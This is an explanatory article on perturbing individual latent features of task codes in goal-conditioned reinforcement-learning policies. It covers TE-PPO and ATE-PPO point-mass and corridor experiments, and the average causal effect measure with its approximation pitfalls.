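# Perturbing Latent Features to Find What Each One Controls in a Goal-Conditioned Policy

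## Goal-conditioned policies, latent features and how a perturbation experiment works

A goal-conditioned policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an agent's observations and a description of a goal and returns the agent's next action. One network can do many tasks because only the description has to change. In many systems, the description is a short vector of learned numbers with no assigned meanings. Input perturbation is a way to find out what each number does. An experimenter starts with the vector for one task, changes a single number, runs the policy and compares the behaviour with that of an unchanged run.

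A small example introduces the reinforcement learning terms. A point starts in the middle of a plane and has to reach one of four goals (Top, Right, Bottom or Left). Its *state* s is its position, given by two coordinates, and its *action* a is its next small move. After every move the environment returns a *reward* r, a single number that is zero everywhere outside the goal region in the harder versions of the task. The *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For the point, a network computes the centre and width of a bell curve over possible moves, and the program draws a move from that curve. A *rollout* is one complete run from a starting state. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

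Researchers use this point as a first test because they can draw everything it does on one sheet of paper. The example script *te_ppo_point* in garage, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, places four goals on a circle in this way.

### How a policy receives its goal

Nothing so far specifies which of the four goals the point should reach. The most direct fix is to train a policy π(a | s, g) that also takes a goal state g as input, here the coordinates of Top. Many systems use whatever observation the environment provides as g. Park, Mann and Levine (2025) argue in *Dual Goal Representations* that these observations often include irrelevant information, such as background noise, and may describe a task poorly.

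A *one-hot label* is cruder. It is a list with one entry per task, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so Top is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Right is (0, 1, 0, 0). The label identifies the task but contains no information about how the tasks resemble each other.

A policy can instead be given a learned *task code*, z = (z₁, z₂, ...), whose coordinates are called *latent features*. A second network turns the label or the goal state into this vector, which is learned along with everything else. What the code contains depends on the training signal, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on the integer line can step one place left or right. A code that holds only the distance to the goal, |s − g|, is enough to compute how good the current position is. But goals one step to the left and one step to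 the right have the same code, so no policy can choose the correct step for both. Using the signed difference s − g solves the problem. The paper's general condition is I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, which means that, given the state S and the code Z, the goal G holds no further information about the best action A.

Learned codes are standard in current work, though they are usually much longer than the few numbers used in the point experiments. Park and colleagues train a code that reflects how many steps separate the goal from other states. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, used codes of 64 numbers for a point in a maze and 256 for simulated walking robots. Every method they knew of joins the code to the state and feeds the combined vector into an ordinary network. *TwinJEPA* (October 2026) describes a setting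 in which the policy trains on randomly sampled codes. At deployment, the system infers a code for the new task and gives it to the policy without further training.

### Encoder, policy and inference network

The first perturbation experiments used an architecture from *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills* (Hausman, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018). An earlier workshop version, *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills*, describes the architecture's three networks.

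The *encoder* receives the one-hot task label t and outputs a probability distribution over codes, p(z | t). The program draws one code from it and joins the code to the current observation. The *policy*, π(a | s, z), receives that combined vector and outputs an action. After the agent has acted for a while, an *inference network*, q, receives a short stretch of the resulting states and actions and predicts which code produced them. Hausman and colleagues withheld the task label from this network so that it had to predict the code from the behaviour alone.

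The inference network also affects what the policy learns, because its accuracy enters the reward. In place of the task reward r, training uses

r̂ = r(s, a) + α₂ log q(z | a, recent states) + α₃ H[π(a | s, z)],

where H is entropy, a measure of spread, and the α's are weights. A separate term rewards the encoder for spreading out the codes of each task. The middle term is high when behaviour gives the code away, so it favours codes with visibly different effects. Hausman and colleagues checked this on a point with two goals, left and right. Without the term, the inference network could predict only the average code of each task, since different codes for one task led to much the same path. With it, the paths varied more and were easier to tell apart.

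This gives some reason to expect that changing a code will change behaviour, but much less reason to expect one coordinate to control one recognisable aspect of behaviour, because nothing in the formula requires that. The formula does not tie codes to labels either. When Hausman and colleagues trained on four task labels, two of which named the same task, the encoder learned nearly identical code distributions for those two.

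They also ran an early experiment similar to the perturbation experiment. They ran the policy with random codes on a simulated robot arm that moves a block, and plotted the block's path. The paths were far more varied when training had included the inference network. Because they changed the whole code at once, the plots show the range of behavior the code can produce, but not what any one coordinate contributes.

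The later experiments started from a version of this design called *TE-PPO*. The name stands for Proximal Policy Optimization with Task Embedding, according to garage's documentation, which cites Hausman and colleagues for the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common training method that limits how far one update can shift the policy's action probabilities. Hausman and colleagues had used a different optimiser, which learns from stored past runs. *Simulator Predictive Control* (2018) also switched to PPO, for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. It uses PPO to train the encoder and the policy, and ordinary supervised prediction to train the inference network.

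Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *Boosting Exploration in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Networks*, added adversarial training and called the result *ATE-PPO*. The encoder first trains with the policy's weights frozen, learning to produce codes that lower the policy's reward but still carry information about the task. The encoder and policy then train together to recover the lost reward. Because an ATE-PPO policy has trained on codes meant to lower its reward, it may be somewhat more tolerant of altered codes than a TE-PPO policy.

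### The perturbation procedure

Kumar and colleagues fix all the features to a given task, such as Top, and then vary one of them. They describe this method in a single sentence, which leaves out some of the decisions needed to carry it out.

1. Choose a task, for example Top.
2. Record its code, z = (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄). The encoder outputs a distribution, so take the mean, or draw one sample and keep it.
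3. Choose a feature zᵢ and a range of values. The values that zᵢ takes across the training tasks are a sensible guide.
4. Replace zᵢ with one value from the range, leave the other coordinates as they were, and hold the new code constant for the whole rollout.
5. Run the policy from the same starting states as an unperturbed run. Because the policy draws its actions at random, either reuse the same random numbers, always take the mean action, or average over many rollouts.
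6. Compare a *readout* with that of the unperturbed run. The readout can be the path, the total reward or the rate of success.
7. Repeat for other values, other features and other tasks.

The software has to support step 4. In garage, the policy class has one function that returns an action for a given task label and another for a given latent vector. A perturbation run needs the second, because the first would pass the label through the encoder and overwrite the change.

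Step 4 is usually written do(zᵢ = a), where a is now a chosen number and not an action. Kumar and colleagues take this notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than observing it. Suppose that a high z₁ always comes with a low z₃ in the codes the encoder produces. An analyst who averages the rollouts with high z₁ has also selected for low z₃, and cannot tell which of the two shaped the paths. Under do(z₁ = a), the experimenter sets z₁ and z₃ keeps its recorded value.

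Let z′ be the recorded code with zᵢ replaced by a. The probability of a particular rollout is then

p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z′) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first factor is the starting state and the last is the environment's response to each action. Neither contains the code, so changing the code affects the run only through the policy. If both runs use the same starting state and random numbers, any difference between them comes from the new value of zᵢ. This result holds for one feature at one value, with the other coordinates at their settings for one task.

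### What "fixing the task" means

The policy never receives the task label. In their derivation, Kumar and colleagues explicitly reduce π(a | s, t, z) to π(a | s, z), because the action no longer depends on the task once the code is given. Petangoda, Pascual-Díaz and colleagues (2019) also note that their trained policy runs without the task labels. Their policy, described in *Disentangled Skill Embeddings for Reinforcement Learning*, takes one code for the goal and another for the physics of the environment.

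An experimenter who "fixes the task to Top and varies z₂" therefore fixes only the rest of Top's code. This doesn't fix the task for the policy, because the new vector may no longer represent Top.

Suppose a code has two features, z₁ and z₂, and the four tasks have the codes Top (0, 1), Right (1, 0), Bottom (0, −1) and Left (−1, 0). Starting from Top, setting z₂ to −1 gives the code for Bottom, so the point moves to Bottom. A plot labelled "Top, z₂ varied" would show the point moving away from the top goal, although the policy did what it learned to do with that input. Starting from Top and setting z₁ to 1 instead gives (1, 1), which belongs to no task. The point might head for the upper right, go to one of the two nearby goals, or do something odd. Training determined the policy's behaviour at and around the four task codes, but its behaviour at (1, 1) depends on how the network extrapolates.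 An *unfamiliar code* is one that is far from every code on which the policy trained.

The region of latent space around a task's code that belongs to that task can be small. In the point experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the encoder's distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.2, so at least 95% of the codes that a trained encoder draws for a task lie within 0.4 of the mean on any given coordinate. A sweep much wider than that soon leaves the task's region.

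Reward can also mislead, because the environment still scores the rollout by the task the experimenter selected. A point that travels neatly to Bottom under a Top reward scores as a failure, so the experimenter can't tell from reward alone whether the policy has switched goals or stopped working.

### Saliency maps and probes

Two better-known techniques resemble input perturbation. A *saliency map* scores each pixel of an image by how strongly a network's output depends on it. Analysts compute the scores from gradients, or by blanking out patches and recording how the output changes. The pixels are part of the observation s, and their positions in the image are known from the start. Perturbing the task code leaves the observation function unchanged and alters a number whose meaning the analyst is trying to discover. A saliency map also normally concerns one output for one image, whereas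 a changed code acts at every step of a rollout. If the first move turns slightly, the point reaches a different position, the policy responds to that position, and the original and perturbed paths can end far apart.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some known quantity, such as the direction of the goal, from the latent features. If the probe predicts well, the features contain information about direction, but the policy may not use it. For example, if an encoder copied the goal's direction into z₂ and the policy's weights on z₂ were all zero, the probe would succeed, but do(z₂ = a) would not change the policy's actions for any a.

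Experiments with long goal codes suggest that a code can contain information that control barely depends on. Sakib and colleagues built codes from exact path lengths in a maze and then added noise to them. At its harshest, one kind of noise left the order of nearby goals almost intact but partly reversed the order of distant ones, whose correlation with true distance fell from 1.00 to −0.41. For a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, success fell by only 6.4 percentage points under one learning algorithm and 5.1 under another, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Control therefore barely depended on the accurate long-range distances in the original code. However, Sakib and colleagues trained a new policy for each corrupted code and kept the noise constant throughout training, so a policy could learn to work with the corrupted version. Their result concerns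 what information a learner needs. To find out which features a finished policy uses, an experimenter has to keep its weights fixed and change its inputs.

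## Evidence from plotted paths: two experiments in a plane

In *Rethinking Learning Dynamics in RL using Adversarial Networks*, another version of the ATE-PPO paper, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) applied the perturbation procedure to two simple systems: a point with four goals around it, and a point that has to leave a narrow corridor. They plotted the resulting paths and presented the work at a deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS 2022. The systems are small by current standards. The policy network had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and the task code held four numbers in both experiments.

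### Why a path in the plane is readable

In the simplest point environments, the policy observes a position and outputs a velocity, so it maps two numbers to two numbers. Julian, Heiden and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling simulation-to-real transfer by learning composable robot skills*, trained the same kind of task code on such a point before they moved to a real robot arm, and gave the point's "high interpretability" as one reason. The environment adds each move to the current position:

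sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ, and therefore aₜ = sₜ₊₁ − sₜ.

Subtracting consecutive positions gives the actions, so a plot with one dot per move shows the whole rollout. A plain line leaves out only the speed. The goals are on the same axes as the path, so readers can easily see which goal the point reached and where it turned.

One exception is at a boundary, where the environment cuts a move short, so different actions can lead to the same position. This matters in the corridor. The other is that a path shows what the policy does only in the places the point visited. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used a four-goal task on which Kumar and colleagues modelled theirs, and examined how their agent valued each possible move from several positions. The values had a single peak at (−2, 0) but two peaks at (2.5, 2.5), which lies between two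 goals. Paths that all begin at the centre show only part of such a policy.

### The point with four goals

Haarnoja and colleagues placed four goals symmetrically around the plane and rewarded the agent for reaching any of them. Their policy received no task code. It sampled its moves from a distribution with several peaks, and its paths led to all four goals, while the paths of a policy trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time, led to only one.

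Hausman and colleagues then gave the policy a task code and removed all reward outside the goal regions. They still used a single task label, so all four goals counted as solutions to one task. The policy found all four goals when the code was a list of zeros and ones. Codes drawn from a Gaussian produced many different paths, but these led to only two of the goals.

In their main text, Kumar and colleagues describe their version in nearly the same terms, as one task with four equally important goals and a sparse reward. But their perturbation experiment starts from "a given task: say Top", so each goal must have had its own label and its own code there. A feature that moves the point from Top to Right therefore switches the policy from one task to another, whereas it would select among solutions to the same task if all four goals shared a label. Having four labels also removes the difficulty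 that Hausman and colleagues had with Gaussian codes, because the encoder can place a separate Gaussian for each goal.

The evidence is weaker because Kumar and colleagues don't report the range over which they varied each feature, the number of rollouts behind each plot, or the random seed of the policy they tested.

The range of the sweep determines whether the policy had been trained on similar codes. A sweep of ±0.3 would stay mostly within the task's own region, while one of ±3 could leave the regions of all four tasks.

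When a changed code leaves no goal clearly more likely from the centre, a chance first move can decide where the point ends up, and on the plot this looks like an effect of the feature. Repeating the rollout helps, but a few runs are not enough. If Right and Top are equally likely, five rollouts will all end at the same goal one time in 16.

The seed matters because the feature names are arbitrary. Nothing in training distinguishes z₁ from z₃, so a second run could give their roles to z₂ and z₄. A description of what z₁ does therefore applies only to one trained network.

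Kumar and colleagues also don't state whether the point could observe its distance to the goal. They cite garage as the source of their baseline code, and garage's point environment returns the point's two coordinates and this distance. At the centre, the distance is the same for all four goals, but after one move it can be enough to identify the goal. For example, if the goals are one unit from the centre and the point is at (0.1, 0.05), the distance is about 0.90 for Right, 0.96 for Top, 1.05 for Bottom and 1.10 for Left. A policy that received this number could work out its goal without the task code. After a perturbation, it would have a code that fitted one goal and a distance that fitted another, and some features might look weaker than they are. Julian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their policy only the position.

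### What each feature did

Changing z₁ separated the top-left from the bottom-right, and changing z₃ separated the top-right from the bottom-left. If these descriptions refer to the goals, z₁ separates Top and Left from Bottom and Right, while z₃ separates Top and Right from Bottom and Left. Changing z₄ had much the same effect as changing z₃, except that it shifted the turning point in the opposite direction. Changing z₂ did almost nothing.

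The plots are good evidence that the policy uses z₁ and z₃, unless chance moves caused the differences. The descriptions of the features are less certain because they generalize from results around one code to the whole code space.

The role of z₄ is the least clear. It may carry the same distinction as z₃ with the sign reversed, giving the policy two inputs for one choice. Or it may alter the route more than the destination. Julian and colleagues found that when training rewarded varied actions, the point stopped going straight to its goal, and each code for a task produced a different route. A feature with that role would also shift the place where a path turns. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by recording the goal each path reached separately from the place where it turned.

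### Do two features pick out all four goals?

The results for z₁ and z₃ suggest a simple scheme that goes beyond what the plots show. Treat each feature as a switch with two positions. If z₁ is on the top-left side and z₃ on the top-right side, the only goal that fits both is Top. Every other combination also leaves exactly one goal:

| | z₃ on the top-right side | z₃ on the bottom-left side |
|---|---|---|
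| **z₁ on the top-left side** | Top | Left |
| **z₁ on the bottom-right side** | Right | Bottom |

Starting from Top's code, moving z₁ to the other side of its range should send the point to Right, moving z₃ should send it to Left, and moving both should send it to Bottom. The prediction for Bottom is an inference, and plots that change only one feature of Top's code cannot test it because it requires changing both.

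A policy could pass the single-feature tests and fail this one. Suppose the network goes to Right whenever z₁ is on the bottom-right side, except when z₄ has the value it has in Bottom's code. During training, this policy reaches Bottom because Bottom's code includes that value of z₄. Starting from Top's code, it goes to Right when z₁ changes and to Left when z₃ changes, as the table predicts. When both change, z₄ still has Top's value, so the point goes to Right instead of Bottom.

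Even a policy that roughly follows the table could fail the test if z₃ and z₄ jointly control the choice of side. For example, the policy might choose between the top-right and bottom-left sides by the sign of z₃ − z₄. If Top's code has z₃ = 0.6 and z₄ = −0.6, the difference is 1.2. Bottom's code has the two values reversed, so its difference is −1.2. Copying only z₃ from Bottom into Top gives −0.6 − (−0.6) = 0, which favours neither side. To switch sides, the point would also need z₄ from Bottom, or a value of z₃ more extreme than any in training.

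A simple, direct test would be to record the codes for Top and Bottom and run the policy on four versions of Top's code: unchanged, with z₁ copied from Bottom, with z₃ copied from Bottom, and with both copied. If the last version reaches Bottom, changing z₁ and z₃ is enough to turn Top into Bottom, even with z₂ and z₄ left at Top's values. If it doesn't, copying z₄ too would show whether z₄ held the missing information. Sweeps starting from each of the four tasks would also help check whether z₁ makes the same split when z₃ is on its other side, but they wouldn't produce the mixed code with two features from each task.

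Each feature might instead add a push along a diagonal, which would produce the same four results as a switch. For example, z₁ could contribute (−1, 1) on its top-left side and (1, −1) on its bottom-right side, while z₃ contributes (1, 1) or (−1, −1). For Top, the sum is (−1, 1) + (1, 1) = (0, 2), which points straight up. Changing z₁ gives (2, 0), changing z₃ gives (−2, 0), and changing both gives (0, −2). The two explanations predict different paths when a feature is halfway between its sides. With z₁ at the midpoint, the pushes add up to (1, 1), and the point sets off towards the empty space between Top and Right, whereas a switch would send it to one goal or the other. A sweep with closely spaced values could distinguish the two explanations, at least from the first few moves, before the policy starts to respond to the point's new position.

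Julian and colleagues tried halfway codes on a harder task. They trained a policy to push a box up, down, left or right of its starting place, then ran it with the average of the codes for two neighbouring goals, such as up and left. The box generally went somewhere between the two goals, but its distance and direction were hard to predict, and the policy was unreliable for half of the new goals they tried. They had trained the policy in simulation and tested it on a real robot, so the transfer may have caused some of the trouble. The result is still a reason to run the Bottom test before believing the table.

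Even if the prediction holds, the two diagonal splits may come more from the choice of coordinates than from anything the policy learned about the plane. In the previous section's invented example, the codes were Top (0, 1), Right (1, 0), Bottom (0, −1) and Left (−1, 0). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives roughly Top (−0.7, 0.7), Right (0.7, 0.7), Bottom (0.7, −0.7) and Left (−0.7, −0.7). The first number now separates Top and Left from Right and Bottom, and the second separates Top and Right from Bottom and Left, which are exactly the splits in the table. A network can undo the rotation in its first-layer weights and behave identically. Yet sweeping a single feature takes the point from Top to Bottom in the original version and from Top to a neighbouring goal in the rotated one. An experimenter who looked at only one version could easily mistake its axes for the policy's natural way of dividing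 up the task.

### The corridor

For the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues adapted an existing navigation task. The point starts at (0, 0) and can move by at most 0.1 in each coordinate per step. Its penalty at each step is its distance from the goal, so it gets useful feedback throughout, unlike the point with the sparse reward. The goals are Right at (1, 0), Top at (0.6, 1) and Bottom at (0.6, −1). One passage mentions five tasks, but the feature descriptions cover these three.

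The point first travels along a corridor, where the environment clips its vertical position to between −0.2 and 0.2. To reach Top or Bottom, it has to move right until it leaves the corridor and then turn, so the paths for all three goals share a narrow band before they separate. Kumar and colleagues describe the resulting skills as diverse in the future but not in the present.

The corridor hides some of the policy's behaviour. A policy that moves up by 0.1 per step reaches the limit after two steps, and one that moves up by 0.04 per step reaches it after five. Both points then move along the same line, although the first policy's upward action is still more than twice as large as the second's. Because subtracting successive positions no longer recovers the action, finding out what a feature does inside the corridor requires recording the policy's outputs as well as the path.

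The range, the number of rollouts and the seed are missing here too, and in this case policies from different seeds varied a good deal. Over five seeds, ATE-PPO had an average return of −102.39 with a spread of 44.44, against −170.03 with a spread of 47.98 for the TE-PPO baseline. The perturbed policy could therefore have been good or poor, which affects how to interpret the paths, since a poor policy may miss a goal even when the code is unperturbed.

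In the perturbation plots, z₁ and z₂ had little effect, z₃ mattered for Top and Right, and z₄ drove the point towards Bottom. Kumar and colleagues add that z₄ "overwrites" the effect of z₃ and forces the point towards its goal.

A path that turns towards Bottom when z₄ changes is not enough to support the claim about overwriting, which concerns two features at once. The two invented policies below would each produce that path.

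One policy has a gate. If z₄ is above 0.5, the policy goes to Bottom whatever the value of z₃, so z₄ really does overwrite z₃. Otherwise, the policy uses z₃ to choose between Top and Right.

The other uses a weighted sum of the two features. After the corridor it computes u = z₃ − 2z₄, then goes up if u is clearly positive, down if u is clearly negative and straight ahead if u is near zero. With z₃ = 1 and z₄ = 0, u is 1 and the point goes to Top. Raising z₄ to 1 makes u equal to −1, and the point goes to Bottom. z₃ still adds 1 to u, so it has not been overwritten, but z₄ outweighs it by subtracting 2.

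The two policies differ when z₄ stays at 1 and z₃ rises to 3. The gated policy still sends the point to Bottom, while in the additive policy u returns to 1 and the point goes to Top. This test changes only one feature, but it has to start from a code that already sends the point to Bottom. If z₃ has no effect there across a wide range, "overwrites" is a fair description. Kumar and colleagues explain their method with Top as the example baseline, and a sweep from Top can't show whether that description is accurate.

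A sweep of z₄ from Top could still give a hint. In the additive policy, z₄ = 0.5 makes u zero, so the point's destination should change from Top to Right to Bottom during the sweep. In the gated policy, it should jump straight from Top to Bottom. A real network could blur this contrast, for example if it added the features but went to Right only for a very narrow range of values. Adding is also a natural solution in this environment because the three goals differ mainly in height (1, 0 and −1), so one feature that pushes up and another that pushes down would be enough to reach them all.

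### What it means when the path does not change

Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons why perturbing z₂ had no effect in the four-goal task. The policy may not use the feature, or the feature may hold a basic skill that all the tasks share.

The shared-skill explanation is weak. It would explain why the encoder gave z₂ the same value for every task, since tasks that need the same skill have no reason to differ there. It doesn't explain why changing that value leaves the path alone. A hidden unit in the policy's first layer computes something like

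h = tanh(w·s + v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + v₄z₄ + b),

where w, the v's and b are fixed after training. If z₂ equals some constant c in every task, the term v₂c acts as an addition to b. The network can use it for something that every task requires, such as moving away from the centre. But an experimenter who changes z₂ changes that term, and the shared skill should suffer. The point might slow down, stay where it is or miss every goal. So a feature that held a basic skill should have a large effect under all four tasks, which is the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found.

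The explanation could still hold if the sweep was too narrow. A tanh unit responds little to small changes when its input is large. Reducing the input from 3 to 2.6 lowers the output only from 0.995 to 0.989, while reducing it to zero switches the unit off. If z₂ helped to hold such units near their upper limit, small changes to z₂ would have no visible effect and a large one would ruin the skill. The explanation could also hold if either z₂ or another feature is enough to make the point leave the centre, because removing z₂ alone would then have no visible effect. Both are possible, but each needs an extra assumption for which the plots offer no evidence, though a wider sweep would test the first.

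The explanation that the policy ignores z₂ requires fewer assumptions. Part of the ATE-PPO objective rewards the encoder for high mutual information between code and task, which measures how well the code identifies the task. With four equally likely tasks, this can't exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the other two features provide those 2 bits by each making a clean two-way split, z₂ can add nothing to this part of the objective.

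The reward for codes that the inference network can predict pushes the other way. If z₂ varied without affecting the path, the network could not infer its value, and the policy would lose some of that reward. The encoder can avoid this loss by keeping z₂ nearly constant, which makes it easy to predict. The recorded codes would therefore help with the interpretation. Nearly constant values would suggest that training never pushed the policy to learn to use z₂, while values that differed between tasks would mean that the encoder put information there that the policy did not use.

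The plots show only that changing z₂ alone left the drawn path almost the same for codes near those tested, from a start at the centre, and over a range the paper doesn't report. z₂ could still affect the point's speed, which a plain line doesn't show, or have a larger effect from other starting positions or when another feature has a different value. The average causal effect of z₂ on reward is also close to zero, but this is weaker additional evidence than it may seem, because the environment calculates reward from the positions along the same kind of path.

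In the corridor plots, z₁ has little effect, but Kumar and colleagues call it an essential feature in the accompanying text on average causal effects. The total reward in this environment is minus the sum of the distances to the goal along the path, so a feature that changes neither the route nor the speed can't change the reward. An effect of z₁ on speed might explain the conflict, but a more ordinary explanation is that the sentence about z₁ may have been copied from the passage on the four-goal task. The corridor passage repeats that one almost word for word, including its remarks about z₂, z₃ and z₄. The description attached to the corridor plots is the better guide to what z₁ did there.

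Kumar and colleagues also conclude from the idle z₂ that the policy learned only the minimum number of skills needed for the four goals, but the number of active features doesn't measure that. Two features with two settings each are enough to distinguish four goals, and this policy responded to three features. Even one feature could be enough in principle, with the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 standing for the four goals. The TE-PPO baseline for the same task had a code of only two numbers, so an idle feature in a code of four may only mean that the code was larger than necessary.

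## Evidence from reward: the average causal effect of each feature

A plotted path shows where a perturbed run went, but not how much the change mattered for the task. To measure that, Kumar and colleagues set one feature to a series of values, recorded the average reward at each value, and subtracted the feature's overall average. The result is the *average causal effect* (ACE). Because it requires only a reward, they could also compute it for a simulated robot arm, for which they made no path plots.

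### The definition

Let f(z) be the average reward that the policy earns on one task, such as Top, when it runs with the code z. The *interventional expectation*, E[f | do(zᵢ = a)], is the average of f when the experimenter sets zᵢ to a and the other features vary as they normally do. The *baseline* bᵢ is the average of that expectation over the range of values that the experimenter tries for zᵢ. Then

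ACE(zᵢ = a) = E[f | do(zᵢ = a)] − bᵢ.

Suppose that setting z₁ to −1, 0 and 1 gives average rewards of 10, 40 and 70. The baseline is the average of these, 40, so the ACEs are −30, 0 and 30. If the average reward is the same at every value of a feature, its ACE is zero everywhere. Otherwise, the ACE is positive at some values and negative at others, because it is measured from the feature's own average. A negative ACE therefore means only that a setting gives less reward than the average across the feature's settings, not that the feature harms the policy.

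The definition comes from *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to the inputs and outputs of ordinary networks. It was meant to measure the importance of one input independently of the particular values of the others. Gradients depend on those values. For example, the gradient of f = x₁x₂ at (5, 1000) is 1000 with respect to x₁ and only 5 with respect to x₂, although the two inputs play identical roles in the formula. Averaging over the other inputs removes this dependence. A path plot from Top's code has the same limitation as the gradient because it shows the effect of a change at only one code.

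### The shortcut

The direct way to compute the expectation is to set zᵢ to a, take the other features from real codes, run the policy with each resulting code and average the rewards. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoided this for ordinary networks because it takes a pass through the whole training set for every value of a, and because the estimates are noisy when there are many inputs. Kumar and colleagues replace the average over many codes with a single code, in three steps:

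1. Let μ be the mean code under the intervention. Its i-th entry is a, and each other entry is the mean of that feature.
2. Approximate f near μ by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion: f(z) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ) · (z − μ).
3. Average both sides. The mean of z − μ is zero, so the gradient term vanishes, leaving E[f | do(zᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ).

The experimenter then needs rollouts from only one code for each value of a. Kumar and colleagues stress that the calculation doesn't require the gradient of f. This matters because f includes the environment as well as the policy, and a reinforcement learning environment doesn't readily supply gradients.

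Step 1 takes the means of the other features from ordinary codes. This is valid if setting one feature leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, p(zⱼ | do(zᵢ = a)) = p(zⱼ). This assumption is weaker than statistical independence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow inputs to be correlated through a common cause, as long as no input causes another. Kumar and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that their codes don't change over time. A better reason is that the encoder computes all four features from the task label before the experimenter overwrites one, so the change can't affect the other three.

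For inputs that cause one another, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits the ACE into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other inputs. The features of a task code don't cause one another, so their ACE has no such indirect part. Changing the code does alter the policy's first move, and therefore everything it observes later, but f covers the whole rollout, so the measured reward already includes those effects.

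### What the shortcut leaves out

A straight-line expansion ignores curvature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep the next term of the series:

E[f | do(zᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ (∂²f/∂zⱼ∂zₖ)(μ) · Cov(zⱼ, zₖ).

The sums run over every feature except zᵢ, which is fixed and so has no variance. The extra term matters when the reward curves strongly in the other features and those features vary a lot.

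If f = x₁x₂² and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, then x₂² is always 1, so the true expectation under do(x₁ = a) is a. The mean of x₂ is 0, so the shortcut gives f(a, 0) = a · 0² = 0, which makes x₁ appear to have no effect even though it completely determines the outcome. The second derivative with respect to x₂ is 2a and the variance of x₂ is 1, so the missing term is ½ · 2a · 1 = a, which accounts for the whole error.

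The shortcut can also produce an effect that doesn't exist. If f = x₁(1 − x₂²), the outcome is 0 for both values that x₂ takes, whatever x₁ is, but the shortcut gives f(a, 0) = a. Both errors occur because the shortcut evaluates the function at x₂ = 0, a value that never occurs in practice.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimated the missing term by moving the inputs a tiny distance to either side of μ and comparing the outputs. On an image classifier with four hidden layers, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. The method would work badly on rollouts because the formula divides by the square of the step size, which they set to 10⁻⁶, so any noise in the measured reward would be multiplied by a trillion.

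When a policy has few tasks, an easier remedy is to average over them directly, without an expansion. To find the effect of setting z₁ to a in the four-goal experiment, an experimenter can take the mean codes of Top, Right, Bottom and Left, replace z₁ with a in each, run the policy with all four and average the rewards. Apart from the encoder's small random spread within each task, this gives the exact expectation over the four tasks' codes, and it takes four times the work of the shortcut.

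### The mean of which codes?

Kumar and colleagues define μ only as the mean of the input vectors when the chosen feature equals a. They don't say whether the other entries are averaged over the codes of one task or of all tasks, which would be different experiments.

The shortcut is reasonable with one task. The encoder's standard deviation is at most 0.2, so each feature's variance is at most 0.04, and the missing term is small unless the reward changes very sharply. Computing the ACE is then like repeating the path experiment numerically, varying each feature around Top's code and recording the reward instead of drawing the path.

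The mean code over all tasks may not match the code of any task. In the earlier invented example, Top and Bottom are at (0, ±1) and Right and Left are at (±1, 0), so the mean is (0, 0). Sweeping z₂ from there passes through the codes for Bottom and Top, so z₂ strongly affects the reward for Top. Sweeping z₁ passes through the codes for Left and Right, which earn no reward on Top, so z₁ could easily look irrelevant. If the sweep starts from Top's code instead, changing z₁ leads to unfamiliar codes such as (1, 1), where the policy may well lose the reward, which would make z₁ look important.

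This concern applies to the real codes too, as another measurement in the paper shows. To compare how widely different training methods spread their codes, Kumar and colleagues computed the squared volume of the box that the task codes span, which was 0.0187 for the four-goal policy and 0.813 for the corridor policy. If the mean of all the codes were equal to one task's code, such as Top's, that code would also be the average of the others, and the box would be flat, with zero volume. So the overall mean is not the code of any task in either environment, although it could lie close to one. The measurement can't settle the matter for the robot arm, because five codes of four numbers always span zero volume. The tiny value reported there, 8.95 × 10⁻⁸, is probably a rounding error.

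Whichever mean they used, the shortcut evaluates the reward along a single line through the space of codes. It therefore measures a feature's effect at only one setting of the other features, which the averaging was meant to avoid.

### How the range affects the result

The ACE plots for the two point environments cover values from −4 to 4. On any one feature, at least 95% of a task's codes fall within a band 0.8 wide. Even without any overlap, the bands for the four goals would cover only 3.2 of the 8 units, so at least 60% of each sweep uses values that are rare in training for every task.

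The range of the sweep affects the baseline as well as the ends of the curve. For example, a policy might earn a reward of 100 when a feature is inside the band for Top and 0 when it is outside. The band covers a tenth of the range from −4 to 4, so a sweep of that range gives a baseline of 10 and an ACE of 90 inside the band and −10 outside. If the experimenter sweeps only the band, the reward is 100 throughout and the ACE is zero. The feature looks essential in the wide sweep because extreme values break the policy, and useless in the narrow one because ordinary variation doesn't matter.

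When Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the ACE to a network that draws handwritten digits, they chose a range that better matched the training distribution. They swept the latent features, which had a standard deviation of 1 in the model's prior, from −3 to 3. This covered nearly all of the values the model was built to handle. They also sampled the other features directly instead of using an expansion.

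### Results for the four goals

In the four-goal task, Kumar and colleagues found that the average causal effect (ACE) of z₂ was close to zero, that the curves for z₃ and z₄ were similar, and that z₁ seemed essential. The effects were large for some goals, with the vertical axis of the ACE plots running from about −80 to 60 for Left and Right and from about −40 to 40 for Top.

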